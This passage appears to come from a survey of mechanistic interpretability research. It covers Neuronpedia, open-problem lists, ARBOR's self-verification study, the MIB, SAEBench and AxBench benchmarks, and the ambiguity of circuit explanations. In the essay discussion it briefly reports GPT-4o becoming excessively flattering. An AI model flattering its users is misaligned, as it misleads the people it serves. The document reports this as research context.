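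Even with new kinds of page, the catalogue includes few large models. Of the 43 listed models, 41 have 32 billion weights or fewer, and the catalogue often covers only a few layers of the large ones. In *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* (November 2025), Neuronpedia announced features for one layer of its largest model so far and feature pages for three layers of the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. Researchers can study individual concepts with features from a few layers, but they need features from every layer to follow a computation from input to output.

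### Who keeps the site running

Neuronpedia depends on a small team and a few regular contributors. David Chanin, who also maintains SAELens, trained the SAEs for five of the 37 releases. In June 2025 Lin apologised for a backlog of volunteers' code that the team had not had time to review.

Neuronpedia's site names Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund as supporters. Unlike NDIF, it lists no government grant. Five of the nine releases featured on its home page also come from Anthropic or its fellows. That doesn't show favouritism, but Neuronpedia could lose both money and much of its newest content if Anthropic's priorities changed.

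Other groups could take over some of the work, because they can download the data and run their own copy of the site. When Lin released the code in 2025, Lin thought the biggest risk was that people would find it too poorly documented or organised to use. Those groups would also have to pay for GPUs to let visitors test features on new text, since the stored pages cannot do this.

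## Lists of open problems and open collaborations

Researchers can look up existing findings on Neuronpedia, but a list of open problems is more useful for choosing a project because it covers what nobody has worked out yet. Mechanism research has two well-known lists. Neel Nanda published "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" in December 2022 for people new to the field. In 2025, about 30 researchers from 18 organisations wrote a review of open problems for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. ARBOR, a project that began at Northeastern University the same year, invited people to work on open questions together in public.

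### What a list can coordinate

People who enter the field without a supervisor have trouble telling which questions are still open and which are small enough to finish. A good list of open problems can save them weeks of reading. It also shows them what experienced researchers would value, which is hard to guess in a field without agreed standards. Established researchers can use it to find neglected subjects.

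However, a list of open problems comes with no funding, and nobody has to work on the problems in it. There is also usually no agreed way to decide when a problem is settled. Mathematicians can settle a conjecture with a proof or a counterexample, but mechanism researchers disagree about what makes an explanation correct, so a question like "How does addition work?" has no clear endpoint.

A list can even cause duplication if nobody records who is working on what. Suppose 30 newcomers each pick one of 339 problems at random and tell no one. They form 30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 339 chance of choosing the same problem, so the expected number of clashes is

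435 ÷ 339 ≈ 1.3

If they all keep to the 64 easiest problems, the expected number rises to 435 ÷ 64 ≈ 6.8. Ratings of difficulty or importance help people choose, but they also lead more people to the same few problems. This duplication matters little when two beginners solve the same exercise, since both learn from it, but two teams that each spend a year on the same question lose much more.

### Nanda's list for newcomers

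Nanda sorted the problems into nine categories, including small language models, circuits in real language models, changes during training, image models and reinforcement learning. For each category he explained why it mattered, gave practical advice and linked to tools. He also graded every problem from A to D by difficulty. The title promises 200 problems, but a public tracker on the document site Coda splits them into 339:

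| Grade | Nanda's guess at the work involved | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A few days to two weeks, after learning the basics | 64 | Explain how a small network sorts a list of fixed length |
| B | At least several weeks | 169 | Explain how a model completes a three-letter acronym |
| C | Two to three months | 91 | Explain how a model adds two-digit numbers |
| D | Unclear, because the researcher must first define the project | 15 | Test whether many tiny, sudden changes add up to the smooth progress seen in training |

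Beginners could attempt the 233 problems graded A or B, more than two-thirds of the total. Nanda deliberately favoured problems they could make progress on and warned that he had left out many important but less concrete ones. He starred the problems that most excited him, a kind of ranking that he called entirely subjective. The tracker has a column for difficulty but none for the stars, so people who choose from it don't see his priorities.

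Jay Bailey made a *spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability*, mainly so that people could scan the problems quickly. Bailey also hoped it would help them find collaborators and avoid repeating one another's work. The Coda tracker has columns where people can report finished work, say what they are working on or ask for help. They do this by submitting a comment, which the maintainer approves. The maintainer asks them to include a date so that others can tell whether someone expressed interest "yesterday or two years ago".

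Only 12 of the 339 problems (about 3.5%) have an entry in these columns, and one person made five of those entries. Ten date from 2023 and two from early 2024, the last from April. A few report results. During a hackathon, one person had studied how models continue sequences such as "1 2 3 4" and found an attention head that seemed to supply the next member for several kinds of sequence. The person called the work "rushed and crude" and planned to continue it. This is the sort of project Nanda wanted to encourage, and it is fairly direct evidence that the list gave at least some newcomers a place to start.

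In July 2024, Nanda added a warning that the list was out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. His main example was that it didn't discuss SAEs. He hoped to write a second version one day. Anyone who finds the tracker without reading Nanda's original posts could easily miss the warning.

### A review for a funder

The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues surveys the field for readers who already know something about it. Apollo Research compiled the review from the views of its many authors, who included university researchers and employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its three main parts cover methods and their foundations, uses of the methods, and "socio-technical" problems, which involve institutions and society as well as technology.

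Its problems are much broader than Nanda's. One is to take apart a network's weights instead of its activations. An SAE can show which concepts are present while a network processes a sentence, but the weights determine how the network computes one concept from another. Another is to automate the search for circuits, so that researchers don't have to repeat months of manual work for each behaviour. A newcomer could not finish either problem in two weeks, and a research group would have to choose a model, a method and a test of success before starting.

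Sharkey and colleagues do not rank the problems. A ranking would have helped a funder decide what to pay for, but the thirty authors would have found it harder to agree on than a list of open problems. The review combines their opinions and comes with a notice that it doesn't necessarily reflect the view of any one of them.

The review criticises companies for selective publishing and conflicts of interest, and asks how governments could use technical progress. The criticism of companies is somewhat more credible because company employees were among the authors, although the notice means that no individual author necessarily endorses it. These institutional problems are also the least suited to a list, because only the companies can decide to publish more of their results, whereas even a student can work on a technical problem such as automatic circuit finding.

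### What happened to the listed problems

Researchers have made progress on many of the questions in Nanda's list. Four of them correspond closely to work described in earlier sections:

| Nanda's question | Later work | State of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| How do heads in the John-and-Mary circuit pass names and positions to one another? | Kissane and colleagues (2024) found features for whether the repeated name stood before or after "and" | Largely answered for positions |
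| Can one kind of ablation fail where the others work? | Miller and colleagues (2024) found a connection that seemed essential when they used zeros and irrelevant when they used activations from another text | Answered with an example, but researchers have no agreed rule for choosing between the two |
| Can a language model spot what a neuron's most activating passages have in common? | OpenAI used GPT-4 to do this in 2023, and Neuronpedia now holds millions of such labels | Routine, though many labels are poor |
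| How do models add two-digit numbers? | Some researchers found numbers arranged on a helix, while Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe features that work like a lookup table | Disputed |

The tracker has no entry for any of the four. Its 12 entries therefore greatly understate how many of the problems people have worked on, and readers can't use it to tell which ones are still open. A newcomer who picked the ablation question from the tracker in 2026 might spend weeks looking for an example that had been public for two years.

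It is unclear whether the list prompted any of this work. Kissane and colleagues could have taken the question about the John-and-Mary circuit from the original study, which had left it open. OpenAI had an obvious reason to try its newest model on neurons, and Miller and colleagues wanted to check the scores that researchers were already reporting for circuits. Nanda also co-authored both Kissane's paper and the joint study by Lindsey and colleagues, so his influence may have come through supervision and conversation rather than the list.

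Citations don't reliably show whether a list of open problems influenced a researcher's choice of project. One researcher may cite a list after finishing a project, only to show that the subject matters, while another may get an idea from the list and forget to mention it. A dated claim on the tracker followed by a paper on the same problem would be better evidence, as would an acknowledgement that the researcher chose the problem from the list. The hackathon project meets that standard better than any of the well-known papers in the table, though its scientific contribution was much smaller.

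The 2025 review has had less time to affect research. Sharkey and colleagues published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, which gives it more standing among academics than a series of forum posts. MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a May 2026 paper by Bussmann, Hu and Ivanitskiy called "Interpreting Language Model Parameters". Parameters are mostly weights, so the title fits the review's question about taking weights apart, but this doesn't show that the review led to the paper. The review described problems that researchers were already discussing, and some of those researchers would have worked on them anyway.

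A course called *AI Interpretability* recommends the review on its website as one of two places for students to look for project ideas. Unlike a list of open problems, the course requires students to hand in a project and has someone assess it. It accepts ambitious but incomplete work, and one project it suggests is replicating and extending a method from the readings. Students can earn a grade for a replication even if it is never published.

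A funder could provide the missing money. Schmidt Sciences is the obvious candidate because it paid for the review, but it is unclear whether it has used the review to choose grants. Evidence of that would be a call for proposals that named the review's problems, or grants that paid for work on them. Nanda's list would suit small prizes or short fellowships better than large grants, because he broke the subject into pieces that one person could finish.

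### ARBOR

David Bau, who leads NDIF, started ARBOR (Analysis of Reasoning Behavior through Open Research) because he thought the usual way of working was wasteful. In Northeastern University's *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models*, Bau says that each laboratory examines "the same basic things" in every new model, so several papers reach similar conclusions. He thought researchers could share the basic questions and the groundwork while still pursuing other projects privately.

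ARBOR posted its questions on GitHub discussion boards. Anyone could join, whether they worked at a university or a company. Early discussions covered deception, how models' reasoning branches, and how models check their answers and backtrack when they find a mistake. Some groups then met by video call, with members in several US states and other countries. Soon after the launch, Northeastern University reported that more than 30 people had taken part.

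Someone can claim a problem on the tracker and then disappear. A list can't fix this, but on a discussion board others can ask how the work is going, suggest an experiment or take over. However, people who post an unfinished idea risk someone else publishing it first. That risk may explain why Bau limited the project to basic questions, where a shared answer would help everyone and no group would gain much from having it alone.

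ARBOR's clearest product is *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of how a model checks its own answers. The researchers, from Harvard, the University of Chicago and Northeastern, state that they did the work as part of ARBOR. They trained an open-weight model with 3 billion weights on a number puzzle called CountDown, using the same kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for its R1 reasoning model. For example, the model might have to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, which it could do with 40 × 14 ÷ 20.

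Training on one puzzle made the model's reasoning very regular. It tried one combination after another and followed each with "(this works)" or a note such as "(not 28)". The researchers therefore knew exactly where the model reached its verdict, and could examine its activations just before it wrote "this" or "not". They approached the mechanism from both ends:

1. **From the output.** They trained probes to tell from the activations whether the model had found a solution. The probes were usually more than 90% accurate after the first few layers. The researchers then used them to find directions in the MLPs that promote words such as "success" or "failed". When they switched off the directions linked to success, the model became less certain but still wrote "this".
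2. **From the input.** The prompt contains the target number, so the researchers expected some attention heads to look back at it. When the model reached a correct answer, 33 of its 576 heads spent at least 10% of their attention on the target. Disabling these heads stopped the model from recognising a correct answer.

To connect the two ends, Lee and colleagues scored each of the 33 heads by how strongly its weights would activate the success directions. They then disabled the heads one at a time in order of score, and found that disabling three was enough to stop the checking. Other ways of scoring the heads produced different sets that also stopped the checking when disabled. They therefore call the three heads a necessary part of what may be a larger circuit, though the other sets suggest that whether these heads are necessary depends on what else the researcher leaves in place.

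Lee and colleagues found similar parts in the original model before the puzzle training and in a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion weights, so the mechanism is not just a product of their training. But the puzzle is unusually convenient because the model can check its answer by comparing two numbers. A model that checks a legal argument or a long proof has no target number to look back at, and they acknowledge that most reasoning tasks lack such a target.

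The study shows that a question discussed in ARBOR could lead to a finished paper by people at different universities. It doesn't show that ARBOR saved any work. Evidence of that would be a group that saw the discussion and dropped a similar project, or joined instead of starting its own. The paper appeared in April 2025, only months after ARBOR began, so its authors may have started some of the work before they joined. It is unclear whether ARBOR is still active in late 2026.

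Many of the same people take part in all these efforts. Nanda, Bau and Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the CountDown study, helped write the 2025 review. The overlap makes it easier to carry ideas between projects, but it also makes the efforts poor evidence of agreement across the field. A question that appears on a list, in a review and on a discussion board may have come from the same few people each time.

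### Should the field converge?

Lists and open projects encourage researchers to work on common questions, but not everyone thinks they should. In a 2025 essay, Potts defended "creative, chaotic" research, partly by citing the history of AI. Potts recalls that researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end, treated computer-generated text as a niche subject, and considered reinforcement learning deeply unfashionable until 2022. All three became central to AI. Anyone with the authority to set the field's priorities could have steered researchers away from them, and Potts worries about doing the same to another subject.

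These examples are real, but people remember the unpopular ideas that succeeded and forget the many that failed, so the examples can't show how often an unpopular idea is worth pursuing. They do show that experts can badly misjudge such ideas. A field with few researchers has to weigh that risk against the risk of spreading them so thinly that nobody finishes or checks anything.

Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should share the goal of producing results people can act on. Potts partly agrees. Potts's essay gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming excessively flattering. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature to find or fix it. Potts says a useful contribution from interpretability in such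 a case would have been convincing, and wants the field to analyse problems that people care about instead of toy examples. Potts and Orgad and colleagues disagree mainly about how much research should have to meet this standard. Potts would let theory and exploratory work continue without an immediate use, while Orgad and colleagues want usefulness to count for more when researchers judge one another's work.

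Nanda's list is a small test of whether anyone can plan the field's research in advance. He knew the subject well and wrote down hundreds of questions, yet within 19 months he thought the list was out of date because it had missed SAEs. In the closest entry, he suggests compressing the activations of many neurons into fewer dimensions and checking whether the resulting directions make sense. An SAE instead spreads the activations over many more features. If funders had paid only for work on the list in 2023, they might have turned down work on the method that soon dominated the field.

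But researchers can also converge without a plan, as many groups did when they took up SAEs soon after Anthropic's 2023 work. A 2026 finding by Arora and colleagues suggests that a model's own neurons often work as well as SAEs. If so, some of that effort would have been better spent elsewhere, and a good list of open problems might have helped by keeping less fashionable questions in view.

Lan and colleagues want researchers to converge on how they test and report their claims. Their proposed guidelines leave researchers free to choose what to study. They would do little to reduce the variety of research, since someone with an unusual theory of how networks add numbers can still state which activations the experiment replaced, and with what. Reviewers could apply the guidelines too rigidly, for example by rejecting a new kind of explanation because it didn't fit an existing test. Revising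 the guidelines regularly would reduce this risk.

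## Common benchmarks and the disagreements they leave

Reporting guidelines let each group choose its own test, provided the group describes it, whereas groups using a benchmark all run the same test. The benchmark's designers fix the models, tasks, prompts and scoring formula, and they publish the results of existing methods as baselines for new methods to beat.

The John-and-Mary task shows why benchmark designers fix even the prompts. GPT-2 small got 99.3% right in one study and 79.7% in another, partly because the studies counted different things. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports a third figure, 92%. Like the study that found 79.7%, it let the network write its own answer, so the gap between 79.7% and 92% probably comes from the prompts.

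Setting a common benchmark also means deciding what to test. Mueller and colleagues call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field", and researchers who reject that claim have little reason to care about the scores.

### MIB's circuit track

MIB uses four open-weight models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Its circuit track has four kinds of task: John-and-Mary sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions. Each prompt is paired with a fixed altered version, which supplies the replacement activations. Researchers develop a method on public data and upload their circuits for scoring on a private test set. For the John-and-Mary task, the private set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public one.

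The scoring works like this:

1. The method rates the importance of every connection in the network.
2. The researcher builds ten circuits from these ratings. The smallest may keep 0.1% of the connections, and the largest may keep them all.
3. For each circuit, the software replaces everything outside it with activations from the altered prompt and measures how strongly the network still prefers the right answer.
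4. It converts this preference to a scale on which 0 is the result with everything replaced and 1 is the result of the full network. This is the circuit's faithfulness, f.
5. It plots f against k, the share of connections kept, and calculates two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits do the task well, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when they behave like the full network. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.4 at every size and another's have 0.9. The first method scores better on CPR (1.4 against 0.9), and the second scores better on CMD (0.1 against 0.4). Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two aims. Some wanted to find the parts that help a model succeed, while others wanted to find every part that affects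 the answer, including harmful ones.

These are some of the results for the John-and-Mary task. The last column comes from a network the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. It gives the probability that a method rates a connection inside that circuit above one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen 2.5 (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
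|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Estimating all the effects from gradients | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| The same, in five steps from one prompt to the other | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Rating whole parts, using gradients | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The five-step gradient method, EAP-IG-inputs, was the best overall. It also needs much less compute than patching, which requires a separate run for every connection. Patching did worse than random on the known circuit, which is surprising because it measures exactly what the gradient methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran patching on too few examples because it is so slow, and that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

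MIB also favours methods that resemble its own test. Circuits scored higher when researchers had found them using activations from altered prompts, as the benchmark does in its evaluation, than when they had used average activations. A group that considers averages the better intervention could fairly object that it lost under a definition of the task it does not share.

### MIB's causal-variable track

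The second track tests whether a method can find where a network stores a particular quantity. The designers write a simple program for each task, such as one that adds two numbers by carrying the one, and entrants say which features hold each of the program's variables. The software then performs an interchange intervention, the test that the Stanford group developed in 2020. The program carries a one for 17 + 25 but not for 30 + 47. If the entrant has found the features that hold the carry, copying them from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should make the network answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of these swaps that produce the predicted answer.

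The averages below cover all layers of each model:

| Features used | Continent of a city, Gemma 2 | Position of the right choice, Llama 3.1 | Carried one, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to pass this test | 75% | 77% | 54% |
| Selected single activations | 66% | 66% | 47% |
| Selected SAE features | 64% | 58% | 38% |
| All the activations together | 48% | 46% | 35% |

The first method, distributed alignment search, has an advantage because it learns its directions from examples of the swaps. The next two rows, single activations and SAE features, make a fairer comparison because the researchers selected both in the same way. The SAE features did no better than single activations, even though people train SAEs to find concepts. These were public SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so the result applies to dictionaries that many groups use, but a better SAE might still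 succeed.

The low scores for arithmetic are harder to interpret because the methods may have missed the carried digit, or these models may add without carrying, as some competing accounts of addition imply. This kind of benchmark can rank methods only if its designers have guessed correctly how the network works.

### SAEBench and AxBench

*SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs only with one another, so it can help a researcher choose between two SAEs but not decide whether to use one at all. Some of its eight measures assess the dictionary itself, including how accurately it rebuilds activations, whether a few features are enough to detect a concept, and whether a language model's labels predict when features are active. Another checks for feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond in some cases because a more specific one responds instead. The rest test SAEs on tasks such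 as removing dangerous knowledge and deleting one concept without disturbing others. One of these tests is RAVEL, a set of questions about cities that MIB also uses.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) addressed that second question by including methods that need no interpretability. It used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's feature labels for each of four layers, two in a 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 and two in a 9-billion-weight version. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept. The benchmark then tested how well each method could detect the concept in new text and steer Gemma to mention it.

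For steering, Gemma answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths. The researchers used five instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to test it. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the final score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

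Marks of 2, 2 and 1 combine to a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0. A steered model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores 0.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
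| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

A method would get a steering score of 0.165 if one answer in twelve were perfect and the rest scored zero. Using the training examples to choose SAE features brought detection up to the level of counting words but didn't improve steering.

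Wu and colleagues warned that the SAEs' low score on AxBench was partly due to the feature labels. If a label is wrong, amplifying the feature brings out some other concept and the SAE scores zero, whereas a prompt that names the concept still works. AxBench therefore tested Neuronpedia's labels together with Google DeepMind's SAEs, and the low score doesn't show which of them failed.

### The 2026 reply

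Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For every feature and tag, they checked how well the feature's activity predicted the tag:

match = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + w × false alarms + misses)

The weight w depends on how common the tag is. With their settings, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss for a tag on 1% of posts. They found these settings by trial and error. They suggest the settings may work because people often mention a topic in passing without tagging it, and a heavy penalty on false alarms favours counting a feature only where it is active through much of a post. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches in each forum.

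On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, features from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which had scored about 0.6 on that model. Prompting still worked better, so the title's claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" is true of some baselines but not of prompting, the simplest one.

| | AxBench | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 for each layer, sampled from Neuronpedia | Up to 50 best matches for each forum |
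| Source of labels | A language model | Tags chosen by people |
| Intervention | Add the feature's direction | Set the feature to a fixed value |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |

The experiments also used different layers, and the reply used SAEs with fewer active features. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for every feature, but this seems mistaken, because Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept.

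The new features and labels probably explain most of the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels in the new set-up, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. The features they selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so selection alone helped. Dropping the check on a feature's output and using SAEs with more active features each made only a modest difference.

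The exchange settled only that Gemma's SAEs contain some features that steer well, which AxBench's average had hidden. But the two studies address different questions. Someone who picks a random feature from a catalogue and trusts its label should still expect the poor results in AxBench, while someone who can search for good features may do much better. Neither result shows how likely the SAE is to have a usable feature for a particular concept that a researcher has in mind.

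The comparison with LoRA is also incomplete. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and didn't train LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting did better with the new labels than with the old ones, perhaps because the new labels were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Both groups' code is public and the models are free, so another group could easily test this.

### Who uses the benchmarks

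The clearest count of MIB's users comes from a 2025 competition at the BlackboxNLP workshop. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports four teams and ten methods. One team shares four members with MIB's authors, and two of the other teams have eight of their nine members in common with each other. Only two separate groups therefore came from outside, which is few for a benchmark whose authors came from 12 organisations.

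The small competition still produced better methods. One team combined several ways of rating connections and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. Another added nonlinear steps to the training and improved the causal-variable scores for Llama 3.1, raising the score for a city's country, for example, from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, even one the network doesn't use, so a higher score may not mean a better explanation.

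Independent entries matter because the most successful interpretability methods in MIB and AxBench came from the benchmarks' own authors. Geiger, who developed distributed alignment search, and Hanna, who developed EAP-IG-inputs, both worked on MIB, and Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 in AxBench. This overlap is unsurprising because people who build good methods also know how to test them, but they may design tests that suit their methods.

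The evidence that researchers used AxBench and SAEBench in 2026 comes from a few individual papers rather than a count, so it can't show how common either has become. Jørgensen and Hansen, one outside group, at the Technical University of Denmark, report AxBench scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites SAEBench, which is weaker evidence of use than a reported score. Its title suggests that researchers have begun to examine the tests as well as the SAEs.

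Barez and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that the field's standards are "still evolving". They also propose their own five-dimension evaluation framework, which suggests that researchers had not already accepted one. Orgad and colleagues also find that the field lacks agreed standards, but they credit AxBench and MIB with starting to fill the gap. Lan and colleagues find no approach to auditing that the field widely accepts and consistently enforces. Fazl Barez is an author of all three papers, so they are not independent evidence of broad agreement. The small number of competition entries is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It supports the survey's judgement, at least up to 2025. Researchers have usable common tests, but few groups had adopted MIB by then.

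### Several circuits for one behaviour

One possible reason for the low uptake is that researchers gain little from running someone else's test. Another is that they don't yet agree on what a correct explanation is, in which case no set of institutions could produce an accepted benchmark. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) strongly supports the second reason. The researchers trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list and check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

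An invented network shows how this can happen. It receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes if exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons, in which ReLU turns negative numbers into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b),  h₂ = ReLU(b − a),  h₃ = ReLU(a + b),  h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = ½(h₁ + h₂) + ½(h₃ − 2h₄), and the answer is yes if the output is above ¼

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Full output | Output with only h₁ and h₂ | Output with only h₃ and h₄ |
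|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who keeps only h₁ and h₂ gets the right answer every time and concludes that the network detects "a without b" or "b without a". Another who keeps only h₃ and h₄ is also right every time, but concludes that the network counts the ones and cancels the count if there are two. The two circuits are the same size and share no neurons, and each stops working if it loses either neuron. Ablating either pair from the full network changes no answers, so a test of necessity would suggest that neither pair matters.

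This network is best described as doing both calculations at once, and a completeness test would show that each circuit leaves something out. Some ambiguity remains, however. When inputs can only be 0 or 1, "a without b" and "a is greater than b" describe h₁ equally well because they are true in exactly the same cases, so no experiment on those inputs can distinguish them.

Méloux and colleagues found the same problem when they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Several algorithms could pass the causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the activation space. Their networks were tiny, so the result doesn't show how many explanations fit a typical behaviour of Llama. A larger network could allow more explanations because it has more parts, but its more varied inputs could also rule some out.

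The competition results hint at the same ambiguity in GPT-2 small. The team that reached a CPR of 2.43 also reported a CMD of 0.03 with the same method on the same task. The two scores must come from different sets of circuits, because a CPR of 2.43 means that the average of f is 1.43 away from 1, and the CMD, which is the average distance of f from 1, can't be smaller than that. Each set may be a good answer to its own question, but a paper that presented either as "the circuit" for the task would mislead readers.

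If several explanations can pass the same tests, a failed replication doesn't always mean someone made a mistake. Two careful groups using the same model and software could each find a different one of the two circuits in the example above, and each could report that it had failed to confirm the other's. The dispute over group composition was partly like this, because both early accounts described something real about the neurons.

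### When a finding carries over to another model

Researchers also lack a rule for deciding when a mechanism found in one model should exist in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the heads within a layer have no natural order. Two copies of a network trained on the same data from different random starting weights may use different heads for the same job, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for them to have "the same" circuit. Trott proposes five kinds of similarity. Applied to the name movers in the John-and-Mary circuit, they would give claims like these:

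| What carries over | Example |
|---|---|
| Function | Other models also have heads that copy the name mentioned only once |
| Development | These heads appear after a similar amount of training |
| Position | They are in similar layers |
| Relations | They depend on other heads that detect the repeated name |
| Configuration | Their weights have a similar geometry |

A finding can pass some of these tests and fail others. Trott studied a very simple kind of attention head, one that attends to the previous token, in four sizes of Pythia model with nine random starts each. The heads appeared at about the same time in every size, after roughly 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens), though somewhat earlier in larger models. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the previous token. The heads' positions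 were much less consistent than their timing, especially between sizes.

This was an easy case because the models came from one family and were trained on the same data, and nearly any language model would benefit from looking at the previous token. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, which doesn't establish what they did with the information. Researchers can't assume that a feature about coffee would be as consistent between Claude and Llama. Until they know which similarities to expect, they can't tell whether a negative result on a second model refutes the original claim or only limits its scope.

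### Three scientific standards

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares four families of methods by three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. A method is reproducible if it finds the same mechanism across repeated runs and small changes in the data, which is stricter than requiring the same numbers from the same code. A method is predictive if its explanations let researchers predict how the model will behave in new conditions.

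| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks (networks built to decide by way of concepts that experts name) | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights read as explanations | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three. Lee and colleagues rate SAEs as not reproducible partly because the features depend on the text used for training. They cite a study in which a feature for refusing requests, found with chat data, failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

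They also explain why such failures matter. Suppose every doctor in a translation model's training data is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the translation masculine could represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is biased, but if it represents "male", the neuron may be working correctly. Only examples from outside the training data can show which one it represents.

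The table summarises the researchers' judgement in a position paper, and they give no scoring rule that another group could apply. It also has no row for circuits or activation patching, which are central to mechanism research and might do better on falsifiability. Elsewhere, Lee and colleagues say that causal methods more often produce claims that an experiment could refute, but that their interventions tend to have inconsistent effects and to influence several behaviours at once. A demanding reader can therefore doubt much of the field's output for reasons unrelated to who holds the weights or which papers get published.

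### Fragmentation after institutional repair

If every researcher could inspect any model, move experiments freely between libraries and build a career on replications, some of the four symptoms of fragmentation would ease more than others.

Duplicated work would probably decline the most. Three groups wrote similar software for saving activations because they had different tools and didn't share code, not because they disagreed about neural networks. But some duplication would go unnoticed, because two groups that found different circuits for the same behaviour might not realise they had studied the same thing.

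Researchers would also recheck far more findings, since the main obstacles to rechecking are the time it takes and the lack of reward. Many of the checks would give clear answers, such as whether a repository lacks code or whether an average covers only one prompt in a batch. Checks of whole explanations would be less conclusive, because finding a second circuit that works doesn't prove the first one wrong.

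Even with better access to computing, groups would study different models, since a student who wants to understand every step needs a smaller network than a company that wants to monitor its product. But fewer groups would have to choose a model by cost. In the BlackboxNLP competition, the team that combined several rating methods submitted results only for the two smallest models, GPT-2 small and Qwen 2.5. Arad and colleagues say such gaps may reflect limited memory or a shortage of GPUs before the deadline. Better access would fill in the missing results, but researchers would still need something like Trott's five kinds of similarity to decide what a difference between two models meant.

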